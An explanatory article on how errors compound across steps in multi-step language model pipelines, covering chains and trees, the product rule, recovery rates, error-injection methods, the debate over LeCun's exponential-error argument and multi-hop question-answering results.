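# How errors compound with depth in multi-step language model pipelines

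## What a multi-step pipeline is and how its errors are measured

A multi-step pipeline is a program that breaks a task into smaller tasks, has a language model do each one, and builds the final answer from the results. Each call to the model gives it a piece of text, the prompt, and the model writes a continuation. Developers use several calls because a model can often answer the smaller questions correctly even when it fails on the large one. But later calls work from the output of earlier ones, so a mistake in one step can cause mistakes in the steps that follow.

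*Compositional Self-Improvement* (Shin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "What year did the person who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763 die?" This question splits into "Who issued the Royal Proclamation of 1763?" (George III) and "What year did George III die?" (1820). If the model answers the first question with George II instead, the next call receives "What year did George II die?" and correctly returns 1760. The final answer is still wrong, but someone who inspected only the last call would find no mistake.

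A *step* is one call to a language model, or to another module such as a search engine or a calculator, that takes inputs and passes on an output. A *subanswer* is a subtask's output, which a later step uses. The step that combines subanswers is their *parent*. *Depth* is the number of steps on the longest path from a first subanswer to the final answer, so the proclamation question has depth two. *Width* is the number of subanswers that a parent combines.

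### Chains and trees

The proclamation question forms a chain, because the step that looks up the year of death needs the name found in the step before it. "How many years passed between the deaths of George II and George III?" forms a tree. Two steps independently look up 1760 and 1820, and a parent of width two subtracts one from the other. *Augmented Language Models* (2023), a survey, makes the same distinction between methods that solve the subproblems independently and then aggregate the answers, and methods in which each subproblem depends on the answers before it.

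Trees get deeper when a subquestion itself needs splitting. In *The Art of SOCRATIC QUESTIONING* (2023), the model attempts a question and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. If the rating is below high, the model generates a new set of subquestions, down to a preset depth, and uses each subanswer as a hint for the question above it.

How an error spreads depends on the pipeline's shape. In a chain, a mistake at one step can affect every later step. In a tree, the branches are separate, so a wrong date for George II cannot affect the lookup for George III, but the parent step that subtracts one result from the other can receive an error from either branch.

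### What each step gets to see

A careful reader could catch the George II error, because a king who died in 1760 could not have issued a proclamation in 1763. Catching it requires seeing the original question together with the king's name or year of death, and pipelines differ in which steps receive both.

*Self-ask*, which Press and colleagues introduced in 2022, has the model write a follow-up question, answer it, and repeat until it writes "So the final answer is". A version in *Graph Neural Network Enhanced Retrieval for Question Answering of LLMs* (2024) also adds retrieved passages to the prompt for each follow-up answer. The model normally works in a single growing transcript, so the step that dates George II's death can draw on the original question, the earlier follow-up question and its answer, "George II". The model could use this context to check the earlier answer, though the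 procedure doesn't require it to.

*Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) introduced *least-to-most prompting*, in which the model lists all the subquestions before it answers any. The prompt for each subquestion contains fixed worked examples, the earlier subquestions with their answers, and the question to answer next. The original question comes last, so its prompt again contains both "George II" and "1763". However, the worked examples encourage the model to reuse earlier answers. In a task where the model must join the last letters of a list of words, the example for "think, machine, learning" starts from the earlier result "ke" for "think, machine" and adds a "g", so a model that imitates it takes the earlier answer as given.

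*Decomposed Prompting* (Khot, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) separates planning from answering. A decomposer (a model with its own prompt) writes one subquestion. An ordinary program, the controller, sends it to a handler, which may be another prompted model, a further decomposer or a search engine, and appends the answer to the decomposer's history. The handler receives only the subquestion and its own examples, so it cannot detect that "What year did George II die?" is the wrong question. The decomposer has the original question and the full history and could write another subquestion, but once it signals that it has no more, the controller returns the last answer unchanged. Since the decomposer picks each subquestion after reading the earlier answers, a wrong subanswer can also change which subquestions follow. This cannot happen in least-to-most prompting, where the list of subquestions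 is fixed. The decomposer may also call itself. To reverse a long list, it halves the list, reverses each half and joins them in the opposite order, which gives a tree that branches in two at every level.

A *role-based multi-agent pipeline* assigns each model call a job. Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, built one with four agents. A Researcher extracts figures from company filings, an Analyst computes changes and ratios, a Writer turns these into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a Reviewer checks that the prose is internally consistent. Each agent after the Researcher receives only the previous agent's text, not the filings. In their example, the Researcher reports Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion, the Analyst calculates an 8.3 percent rise from that figure, the Writer attributes the rise to supply chains, and the Reviewer approves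 the text. If the proclamation answer were passed along in the same way, it might reach the last agent as "the issuer died in 1760", without the mistaken name. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, compare sequential workflows with other layouts: voting, debate, hierarchies, feedback rounds and meshes.

Giving every step the full history is not always best. A full history keeps the model's own earlier mistakes in its context even when the current step does not need them as inputs, and their presence may lower the model's accuracy on that step, an effect called *self-conditioning*. Designers can also choose how to present the history. In their multi-hop experiments (questions that take several linked lookups), Shin and colleagues give the final step the source passages, the original question and the earlier answers, under a heading that warns that these "may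 be incorrect".

### Where an error comes from

A pipeline that splits a question into subquestions can fail because the split is bad. If a subquestion omits the date and asks only "Who issued the Royal Proclamation?", several monarchs are defensible answers, and the chain may start from any of them. In *Is a Question Decomposition Unit All We Need?*, Patel, Mishra and colleagues (2022) split 50 questions from each of eight datasets by hand. When GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the splits instead, the last subquestion often used the wrong arithmetic operation. Some of the handwritten subquestions were also so open-ended that the models struggled to answer them.

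The subanswer "George II" is wrong, and an incomplete subanswer is wrong too. Patel and colleagues describe opening steps that should collect every candidate but miss some, so later steps may have to choose from a list that doesn't include the right answer.

The remaining source of error is a wrong combination, where the subanswers are all right but the parent combines them incorrectly. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a model has the correct pieces "dte" and "w" but joins them into "dte". Sometimes the combining rule itself is wrong. One of the addition problems in *Compositional Self-Improvement* splits 1160 + 2245 into 11 + 22 and 60 + 45. The block sums, 33 and 105, are both right, but writing them side by side gives 33105 instead of the true sum, 3405. A better model would not help here, because the rule doesn't carry the 1 from 105 into the next block.

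*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines the *compositionality gap* as the share of examples on which a model answers both single hops correctly but gets the two-hop question wrong. In that paper, the model answers the two-hop question in one go, without passing a subanswer from one step to the next, so the gap is better read as a reason to build pipelines than as an error inside one.

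A wrong output is an *introduced error* if all the step's inputs were right, and an *inherited error* if it comes from a wrong input. Naming George II is an introduced error, and the resulting answer, 1760, is an inherited one. A wrong combination is an error introduced at the parent, and a bad split is one introduced at the step that wrote it. Any errors that follow from a bad split are inherited.

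Whether a step counts as wrong depends on the standard used to judge it. The dating step's answer of 1760 is right for the question it received but wrong according to the answer key for the original chain. Shin and colleagues use both standards. In their theory, a component is wrong only if it fails the query it was given. But in their audit of multi-hop answers, they compare each step with the dataset's published answer, so an inherited 1760 would count as a step error. They therefore also report where the earliest wrong step in each chain lies.

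### Four ways to measure

The easiest measurement is *end-to-end accuracy by depth*: run tasks of increasing depth and record the share of right final answers. Zhou and colleagues did this for the letter task with 500 lists at each length they tested, from 4 words up to 12. Any theory has to match the resulting curve, including the *product rule*, which predicts that end-to-end accuracy equals the product of the step accuracies. The curve doesn't show why accuracy falls, since, as Yu and colleagues point out, quite different patterns of adopting and correcting errors can lead to the same score for the final answer. Depth also rarely changes alone, because deeper tasks tend to have longer prompts. Size is a poor guide to difficulty too, since a short sum with many carries may be harder than a long sum with few.

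To measure individual steps, researchers log the intermediate outputs and compute each step's *accuracy conditional on the inputs*. The *step accuracy*, s, is the probability that a step's output is right when all its inputs are right. The *recovery rate*, r, is the probability that its output is right when at least one input is wrong, whatever the reason. For example, a step that has to decide whether George III died later than George II will still answer yes if it receives 1810 instead of 1820 as the year George III died. This run counts toward r even though no step caught the error. The narrower *catch rate* is the share of wrong subanswers that the receiving step flags, rejects or replaces.

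A gap between s and r does not prove that wrong inputs caused the later failures, because questions that defeat an early step are probably harder than average, and a later step might have failed on them even with perfect inputs. Scoring can also distort the results. In their multi-hop audit, Shin and colleagues accept alternative wordings for final answers but not for intermediate ones, so a correct name in an unlisted form can look like a wrong subanswer followed by a recovery. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a harder case, in a travel-planning pipeline of three agents. When agents discuss each other's output, a scorer that compares every message with reference facts can count an error against an agent that was only reporting it. If the dating step had written that George II could not be the issuer, such a scorer might have recorded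 a new error when the step had in fact caught an earlier one.

In *gold substitution*, the experimenter replaces a step's output with the known right answer (George II with George III, for example), reruns the later steps, and measures how much their outputs improve. If every subanswer is right and the final answer is still wrong, the error came from splitting the question or combining the subanswers. Shin and colleagues use this method to bound the rate of wrong final answers. Let ρ be that rate, ε the probability that at least one subanswer is wrong, and ξ the rate of wrong final answers that remains after gold substitution. The original and corrected runs can differ only where some subanswer was wrong, so |ρ − ξ| ≤ ε, which gives ρ ≤ ε + ξ. The bound does not require errors to be independent.

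Gold substitution requires a correct subanswer. Multi-hop datasets often supply one, but no single correct text exists for the Writer's 300 to 500 words of prose. Substitution also changes what the later steps have to do, since finding the date of George III's death is a different lookup from finding the date of George II's. It can even turn a right final answer into a wrong one, because a wrong subanswer occasionally cancels out an error in how the subanswers are combined. Gold substitution also doesn't show whether the parent would have noticed the mistake.

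In *error injection*, researchers replace a correct intermediate output with a wrong one and observe how it affects later steps. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of human readers, inserted one manually verified error into each of 42 otherwise correct reasoning traces, because natural errors are hard to control and the experiment required the location of each error to be known. Yu and colleagues pair every perturbed run with a reference run of the same question under the same settings. They also distinguish between injecting an error at a single agent and injecting it into material that all the agents receive. Only single-agent injection isolates how errors pass from one agent to another, because shared material exposes every agent to the error directly.

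Injecting errors also lets researchers measure a *survival rate*, the share of errors present at an early step that are still in the final output. They must match the logged errors to the text carefully. About 3 percent of the errors that Singh and Pawar planted were not matched even at the starting stage, because their log held a figure such as 71200 where the text had $71.2B.

How often a step catches an injected error depends heavily on which error the experimenter picked. For example, George II fails the date test, but George Grenville, who was prime minister in 1763 and died in 1770, passes it. Singh and Pawar found that models detected altered percentages more easily than altered dollar amounts, many of which stayed within a plausible range. Detection also depends on when the error is injected. In *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026), the experimenters change a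 tool request after the model has written it and before the tool runs, so that a query about London becomes one about Manchester. The model therefore can't reject the wrong city beforehand and can only notice that the result looks odd.

It is unclear whether natural errors are harder to spot than injected ones. A model that mistook George II for the issuer will plausibly accept that answer on a second reading, whereas a planted name conflicts with what the model would have written. On the other hand, a natural error may be surrounded by hedges and muddled working, which could make it easier to spot and which a clean swap removes. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) gives some reason to think natural errors are harder to spot. Models trained on planted errors learned to correct those errors but did not reliably learn to correct the mistakes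 they were prone to make themselves. The experiment concerned training within a single line of reasoning, so it does not settle the question for pipelines, but it is a reason not to treat the catch rate for injected errors as the catch rate for real ones.

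## When error rates multiply and when they do not

Suppose each step in a chain is right 95 percent of the time when its input is right. Two steps in a row both succeed in about 90 percent of runs (0.95 × 0.95), and ten in a row succeed in about 60 percent. The final answer may be right more often than that, because some of the other 40 percent of runs may recover from their mistake. The numerical examples here use made-up accuracies unless a source is named.

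### The product rule for a chain

The probability that all n steps of a chain succeed is the probability that the first succeeds, times the probability that the second succeeds given that the first did, and so on. This holds for any sequence of events. If every factor equals the same step accuracy s, the product is sⁿ. If, in addition, a run with a wrong step always ends in a wrong answer, sⁿ is also the end-to-end accuracy, which is the simplest form of the product rule.

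Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the rule to work out how long a task can be before a model's success rate drops to a chosen target. Setting s to the power H equal to the target and taking logarithms gives the *horizon*:

H = ln(target success) / ln(s)

With s = 0.95 and a target of one half, H is 13.5, so a chain of 13 steps succeeds slightly more than half the time and a chain of 14 slightly less. At s = 0.99, the horizon is 69 steps. Raising the target to nine successes in ten shortens it to 10 steps.

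When step accuracy s is close to 1, the horizon for a target of one half is roughly 0.69 / (1 − s), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. The same small gain in s therefore adds many more steps when s is already high. Raising s from 0.80 to 0.81 adds about a fifth of a step, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds about 35 steps. Sinha and colleagues argue on this basis that slowing progress on short tasks can be misleading. Doubling the horizon from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16 requires raising s from 0.50 to 0.71, 0.84, 0.92 and 0.96, so each doubling needs a smaller gain than the one before.

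The formula rests on three assumptions: step accuracy is constant along the chain, errors are independent (success at one step does not change the chance of success at the next), and no run recovers after an error. Sinha and colleagues make these assumptions only for this derivation. In their own experiments on long runs of simple additions, they found that step accuracy was not constant.

Independence matters most when someone tests each step separately and multiplies the averages. Suppose a model names the issuer of a proclamation correctly 90 percent of the time and, in a separate test, dates a king's death correctly 90 percent of the time. The product is 81 percent. But if obscure monarchs cause both kinds of failure, the two steps tend to fail on the same questions, and the chain succeeds more than 81 percent of the time, up to 90 percent if the failures overlap completely.

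### Trees, and when splitting a problem pays

In a tree, the number of factors depends on the total number of steps rather than the depth. A tree of width two with four levels has 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 15 steps. If each step has an accuracy of 0.95 and no later step corrects an error, the final answer is right 46 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for a four-step chain. Arranging a long job as a tree shortens the path from an error to the final answer, but it doesn't reduce the number of steps that must be correct.

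Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, write this as a recursive formula. In their method, a model splits a problem X₀ into w subproblems, solves the small ones directly, splits the large ones again, and merges the results. Let d be the probability that it splits X₀ correctly, m the probability that it merges the subanswers correctly, and u(X) its accuracy when it answers a problem X directly. The accuracy A of the whole method is

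A(X₀) = d × m × A(X₁) × A(X₂) × … × A(X_w)

A equals u when the model answers a subproblem directly. When the model splits the subproblem again, A comes from applying the same formula one level down, with new values of d and m.

Suppose a model is asked how many years passed between the deaths of George II and George III. It splits the question correctly with probability 0.98, finds each date with probability 0.95, and subtracts correctly with probability 0.97. The accuracy of this method is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.97, or about 0.86. If the model could answer the question directly with an accuracy of 0.88, splitting it would slightly reduce accuracy.

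Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two conditions that must hold before splitting can beat a direct answer:

- d × m > u(X₀). Splitting and merging together must be more reliable than solving the whole problem outright.
- u(Xᵢ) > u(X₀) for every subproblem Xᵢ. Each subproblem must be easier than the whole.

Every factor in the formula is at most 1, so the product can't exceed any one factor or the product of any group of them. If d × m is no larger than u(X₀), then A(X₀) isn't either. But meeting the conditions does not guarantee a gain. In the example of the two kings, d × m and the accuracy of each lookup are all 0.95, which is above 0.88, yet splitting still lowers accuracy.

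The condition on subproblems is also too strict when the model splits a subproblem again. The proof assumes that further splitting never beats answering the subproblem directly, which is false in the cases where the method is useful. Suppose a model answers the original problem directly with an accuracy of 0.3 and one of its subproblems with an accuracy of 0.2, but reaches 0.94 on that subproblem by splitting it further. The subproblem breaks the condition, yet the formula still allows the method to beat 0.3 on the original problem. The method's accuracy on each subproblem, including any further splitting, is what has to exceed u(X₀).

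Both conditions also depend on a run failing whenever any part of it fails. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues relax this themselves, since their merge prompt tells the model that it may fix mistakes in the subanswers. Let R be the probability that the split and all the subanswers are right, and r the parent's recovery rate. The accuracy is then

A(X₀) = R × m + (1 − R) × r

The second term allows the method to succeed after a bad split or a wrong subanswer, so the old upper limits no longer apply. Suppose a parent with bad subanswers does as well as it would have from scratch, so that r = u(X₀). Splitting then helps whenever merging right subanswers is easier than solving the problem outright, however rarely the subanswers are right. With u(X₀) = 0.6, m = 0.95 and R = 0.4, the accuracy is 0.74. This holds even if the model splits the problem correctly only half the time, in which case d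 × m is 0.475 and the first condition fails.

Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues describe a merge step that can repair errors as another attempt at the original problem with extra context, and conclude that its success no longer depends on how accurate the subanswers are. That would be true only if m and r were equal, meaning that the merge step did equally well with right and wrong subanswers. If wrong subanswers mislead the parent, and r is 0.2 instead of 0.6 in the last example, R has to exceed 0.53 for splitting to improve accuracy. The repairs they observed also involved an unusually obvious fault, a subproblem that had lost its data, such as an instruction to reverse a list with no list after it.

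### When later steps can recover

The same reasoning applies at every step of a chain. Let a(k) be the probability that the output of step k is right, with a(0) = 1 for a right start. The next step is right with probability s if its input is right and with probability r if its input is wrong, so

a(k+1) = s × a(k) + r × (1 − a(k))

If r = 0, this is the product rule again. If r is above zero, accuracy stops falling once as many runs recover at each step as go wrong, which happens at

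r / (1 − s + r)

With s = 0.95 and r = 0.2, that level is 0.80. Ten steps after a correct start, accuracy is 0.81 with recovery and 0.60 without it. After a hundred steps, it is 0.80 with recovery and less than 0.01 without it. Errors compound over the first few steps in both cases, but with recovery, accuracy then levels off.

A parent of width two has correct inputs only if both subanswers are correct. If the branches err independently, the probability that both are correct is a(k)², which replaces a(k) on the right-hand side of the recursion. With s = 0.95 throughout, the accuracy of the final answer is as follows.

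| Depth | Chain, r = 0 | Chain, r = 0.2 | Width-two tree, r = 0 | Width-two tree, r = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.81 | below 0.01 | 0.25 |

Recovery raises the 15-step tree's accuracy from 0.46 to 0.65. But a deep tree's accuracy falls to about 0.25 at the same recovery rate that keeps a long chain at 0.80. Near the top of such a tree, almost every parent receives at least one wrong subanswer, so the parent's accuracy is not much better than its recovery rate. A deep tree of width two would need r = 0.5 to stay at about 0.76.

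These figures for trees are probably somewhat pessimistic. If the two branches tend to fail on the same questions, the chance that both are right is closer to a(k) than to its square. A parent with one wrong subanswer out of two also has more correct information than a parent with two wrong ones, but using a single value of r treats the two cases the same.

A constant r may be too optimistic for chains, though. If a pipeline stops passing on the evidence against a wrong subanswer, for example by giving later steps only "1760", r drops to nearly zero from that point on, and any remaining error stays in.

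A flat curve also doesn't prove that steps detect errors. In a chain that tracks which side of a coin is up through a series of turns, a step that receives the wrong side passes on the right one only if it makes a mistake that cancels the earlier error. Here r is 1 − s, and with s = 0.95 accuracy levels off at 0.5, which is no better than guessing. Sinha and colleagues made such cancellations rare in their running sums by drawing the numbers from a wide range, −99 to 99.

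### When difficulty varies

Even without recovery, average accuracy can fall more slowly than the product rule predicts if some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with s = 1, and half are hard, with s = 0.9. After ten steps, all the easy tasks and 35 percent of the hard ones succeed, so the average accuracy is 0.67. The product rule, applied to the average step accuracy of 0.95, predicts 0.60. After fifty steps, the average accuracy is 0.50, while the product rule predicts 0.08.

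Runs on hard tasks tend to fail earlier, so after ten steps, 74 percent of the runs that are still correct are on easy tasks. The chance that a surviving run gets the next step right has risen from 0.95 to 0.97, although the model hasn't got better at either kind of task.

A mix of easy and hard tasks can look exactly like recovery. Accuracy on the mix after n steps is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ, the same formula as for the coin-tracking chain with s = 0.95 and r = 0.05, so we cannot tell the two apart from end-to-end data, however much we collect. We can tell them apart from logs of the intermediate outputs, because no run in the mixed set ever goes from wrong to right.

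Variation between the steps of a single task makes the product rule too optimistic, whereas variation between tasks makes it too pessimistic. Suppose one step out of ten has an accuracy of 0.5 and the other nine never fail. The average step accuracy is 0.95, so the product rule predicts a success rate of 0.95^10, or about 0.60, but the chain succeeds only half the time. The average alone is therefore not enough to tell whether the rule's estimate is too high or too low.

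### When step accuracy falls along the chain

Later steps may be less accurate than earlier ones, for example because the prompt keeps getting longer. If step accuracy starts at 0.95 and drops by one percentage point per step, reaching 0.86 at the tenth, the ten-step chain succeeds 37 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent if accuracy stayed at 0.95. A horizon calculated from the first step's accuracy would be far too long.

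*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) models a different cause, self-conditioning on earlier errors. If q is the failure rate of a step when all the steps before it are right, and c is the strength of the effect, the failure rate at step t is roughly q(1 + c)^(t − 1). With q = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the tenth step fails about 12 percent of the time. The paper presents this as a qualitative approximation and does not estimate q or c from data.

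Multiplying these rising failure rates together does not give the chance of a flawless run, because this kind of self-conditioning starts only after the first error. By then, a chain that can't recover has already failed. Self-conditioning therefore lowers end-to-end accuracy only in runs that could still have ended correctly, either by recovering or because the final answer didn't depend on the early mistake. It can do so by making recovery less likely. If it cut r from 0.2 to 0.1 in the chain with s = 0.95, accuracy after ten steps would fall from 0.81 to 0.73.

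A long context may lower accuracy even when every earlier output is right, which directly makes accuracy decay faster. Sinha and colleagues separated this effect from self-conditioning by editing the earlier answers in a model's history. They found that self-conditioning disappeared in the "thinking" models they tested, which reason at length before they answer.

### LeCun's argument and the replies

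The best-known use of the product rule is for single *tokens*, the words or parts of words that a language model writes. Such models are *autoregressive*, meaning they produce one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it. Yann LeCun, a machine-learning researcher then at Meta and New York University, argued in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard (LeCun, 2024), that this makes them unreliable in principle and that they "are doomed" without a major redesign. He lets e be the probability that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially with n. If e is 1 percent, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37 percent of the time.

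LeCun called the assumption of independence "a very strong assumption" in an interview with Lex Fridman, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. Fridman asked whether models might still drift back towards the truth, since true statements are common in their training data. LeCun disagreed, saying that developers can train a model on the questions most people ask, but the space of possible prompts is so large that training can cover only a tiny part of it. When he showed the formula again at a New York University seminar in September 2025, his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*.

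If e is defined as the chance of leaving the set of correct answers for good, recovery is impossible by definition, but a wrong token is not always an error. A model that writes "George II, or rather George III" has written a wrong name and still given an acceptable answer. Under this definition, e depends on how well the model corrects itself and may be far lower than the rate at which it writes wrong words. The formula does not show that e is large, or that it stays the same as the answer grows.

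Most replies to LeCun deny that errors are permanent. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model that reasons in writing can put down a wrong answer, revise it and end up with a right one, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) credits this objection to the writer Gwern. It is a good objection to the claim that errors only accumulate, but it doesn't show how often models recover, and the level at which accuracy settles depends on that.

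Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but questions whether its assumptions fit real systems. The assumptions are that the error probability is constant, that errors are independent, and that errors can't be repaired. He mainly disputes the third. He proposes a process with two states, on track and off track, and some probability at each step of getting back on track, which is equivalent to the recovery recursion. It is meant to describe systems with a *verifier*, such as the type-checker of the proof language Lean, which rejects an invalid step so that the model can go back and try again. If the recoverable model fits better, Miranda argues, the important difference is between systems with and without a verifier, and the case for abandoning autoregressive models is weaker.

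Miranda proposes to test which model better fits the curve of success against length, but he reports no measurements. The test would also need a record of whether individual runs went off track and came back, because a mix of easy and hard proofs can flatten the curve in the same way as recovery.

A follow-up post, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026), attributes the compounding to models choosing one token at a time and, in the simplified picture, never revising earlier choices. *Energy-based models*, which LeCun recommends, score a complete output instead. This avoids a series of choices whose errors could compound, but converting the scores into probabilities requires a sum over all possible outputs, which is too large to compute.

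Some recent theory still assumes that a model cannot recover from an error. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) measures the distance between a model's output and a reference text, and assumes that adding a token to each never brings them closer. This is reasonable when the distance is a count of mismatched words, but it excludes any output that contains a mistake and then its correction, such as a program in which a later line overwrites an earlier wrong value.

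Other critics question whether errors are independent. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) starts from that assumption but mainly explores Fridman's possibility, that the model recovers by correcting itself. A commenter under *Contra LeCun* comes closer to an objection to independence, arguing that a model's choices depend strongly on one another because a text that has started in one direction tends to remain consistent with it. The commenter expects errors to reappear on a larger scale, where longer passages have to fit together, but to spread more slowly there. Dependence helps slow the decay if successes tend to occur together in the same runs, as they do in a mix of easy and hard tasks, but it doesn't guarantee slower decay by itself.

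*Beyond Exponential Decay* denies that the error rate is uniform. It distinguishes k *key tokens*, which hold the long-range structure of a text together and have an error rate of e_key, from the remaining n − k tokens, which have a much lower error rate of e_non. The probability of a correct output is then about

(1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The paper attributes the simple model's failure to averaging over these two groups, but at any fixed length averaging introduces little error. In a text of 1,000 tokens, if 10 key tokens have an error rate of 1 percent and the rest have a rate of 0.01 percent, the two-rate formula gives a 0.82 probability of no errors. A uniform error rate with the same average gives the same result. The two differ when the text grows to 2,000 tokens but still has only 10 key tokens. The two-rate formula then gives 0.74, while the average rate from the shorter text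 gives 0.67. The paper's argument therefore holds only if key tokens become rarer as texts grow, and even then the ordinary tokens still produce a slow exponential decay.

One defence of LeCun holds that the error rate rises as the output grows, rather than staying constant. *Contra LeCun* quotes a commenter called Razied, who argues that every token a model generates takes it slightly further from the human-written text it learned from, which makes its predictions worse. In his example, a model writing chess commentary writes that a queen has been taken when it hasn't, continues as if this were true, and ends up proposing nonsensical moves. Correcting this would require training data full of the model's own mistakes, each followed by a correction, and Razied doubts that anyone could collect enough. Because this drift begins before the first outright mistake, it could, unlike self-conditioning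 on past errors, lower the accuracy of runs that are still correct.

The discussion under the post includes a mathematical version of the argument. If a model's predictions differ at all from the true distribution of human text, then as its output gets longer, it becomes exponentially less probable as human writing than a typical human passage of the same length. The post's author replies that improbable text need not be wrong, as long as each continuation makes sense given what came before. A participant who had defended LeCun's argument partly agrees, and suggests that models may stay grammatical at any length because the internet is full of small slips followed by correct text. He still expects trouble in areas such as scientific papers, where people rarely publish their false starts and corrections.

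These replies apply only partly to pipelines. Skill at self-correction helps a model that writes everything in one transcript, but it can't help a handler in decomposed prompting, because the handler never receives the original question. The assumption that errors are permanent may therefore be more accurate for a pipeline in which each step receives only the previous output than for the single model LeCun had in mind.

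## Errors in multi-hop questions answered through subquestions

Multi-hop questions are a good test of these predictions because some datasets include the subquestions and their correct answers. Researchers can then score every step of a chain and find the first error. But a model can fail even when it knows every fact it needs, and the product rule does not cover that case.

### Knowing both facts and missing the answer

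In their 2022 paper introducing self-ask, Press and colleagues also described the compositionality gap, which is how often a model gets a two-hop question wrong despite answering both of its single-hop questions correctly. For example, a model may correctly answer that George III issued a proclamation and that he died in 1820, yet give the wrong year when asked when the proclamation's issuer died.

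*CofCA* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) tested several models on 300 Wikipedia passages that a language model had rewritten with changed names and details, so that remembered facts would be of little use. It scored each two-hop question along with its two subquestions. When both subanswers were right, GPT-3.5 still missed the two-hop question 41 percent of the time, GPT-4 missed it 25 percent of the time, and o1-preview, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, missed it 18 percent of the time. These percentages are calculated from the paper's published counts.

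Those tests gave the model the facts in a passage. The gap can be much larger when a model has to recall both facts from its training and answer directly. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with attributes such as a birthday, an employer and a friend. For people who appeared only in plain biographies, the models answered 97 percent of single-fact questions correctly, but only about 1 percent of questions such as "When was X's friend born?"

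If two lookups each succeed 97 percent of the time, the product rule predicts 94 percent accuracy on the combined question. This is far too high because the rule leaves out the step of joining the two results. The recursive formula for splitting a problem includes that step as the factor m, the probability of a correct merge, which is close to zero here.

Karmim and colleagues then added text that joined two facts, but for only some of the people. Accuracy on new two-hop questions about those people rose to as much as 76 percent, but for everyone else it never exceeded 2 percent. Three-hop accuracy stayed at 1 or 2 percent for both groups. The models had apparently learned associations about particular people rather than a general way to link facts. The largest model in the study had only 774 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training), but Karmim and colleagues note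 that Press and colleagues found the gap in models of up to 175 billion.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, looked inside a small model to see why this happens. The model learned its facts as strings of symbols and has eight layers, which process the input one after another. On a two-hop question, the lower layers identify the intermediate entity (George III, in our example) by about the fifth layer, and the upper layers then have to look up a second fact about him. But on single-fact questions, the lower layers have already found the answer by that point, so the upper layers learn only to turn it into output. The model therefore succeeded on new two-hop questions only if the second fact had served as a second hop in training. This is consistent with the biography experiment, where the people in the second group never appeared in text that joined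 two facts.

When Zhang and colleagues sent the model's internal state through the same layers a second time, the model succeeded on all the types of two-hop question they tested. Self-ask plausibly works for a similar reason. Once the model has written down "George III", the next step is an ordinary single-hop question, which the model processes from the bottom layer again.

In *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence*, Astaraki, Arshi Saloot and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models on chemistry questions of one to four hops. (In RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, a search supplies passages for the model to use.) When GPT-4o received all the passages it needed, it was right 56 percent of the time if it replied in about ten tokens and 78 percent if it was told to reason step by step. A pipeline that let it search and write partial answers over up to five rounds reached 82 percent.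 Most of the improvement therefore came from writing out the reasoning, which does not require a pipeline.

### Accuracy with two, three and four hops

MuSiQue, a 2022 dataset, contains questions of two to four hops with their subquestions. Shin and colleagues used it to compare direct answers with answers built from subanswers, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters. They first trained each model on about a thousand single-hop questions. Each test question came with its passages. To build an answer from subanswers, the model answered the dataset's subquestions in order, with each answer filled into the next subquestion.

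The table gives the percentage of right answers and the percentage predicted by the product rule, assuming that every step is equally accurate and that two-hop accuracy is the square of step accuracy. Under these assumptions, the largest model has a step accuracy of 0.80.

| Model | Method | 2 hops | 3 hops | 4 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | Direct | 22.4 | 24.0 | 21.4 |
| 2B | Subquestions | 50.5 | 48.9 | 36.8 |
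| 2B | Product rule, fitted to 2 hops | 50.5 | 35.9 | 25.5 |
| 4B | Direct | 34.0 | 32.7 | 31.8 |
| 4B | Subquestions | 60.5 | 58.6 | 44.3 |
| 4B | Product rule, fitted to 2 hops | 60.5 | 47.1 | 36.6 |
| 9B | Direct | 43.1 | 39.2 | 38.3 |
| 9B | Subquestions | 63.4 | 55.7 | 43.9 |
| 9B | Product rule, fitted to 2 hops | 63.4 | 50.5 | 40.2 |

Subquestions helped at every number of hops, but they helped less as the number grew. For the 9B model, their advantage over a direct answer fell from 20 points at two hops to 6 at four. Shin and colleagues attribute the low four-hop scores to the need for four correct subanswers.

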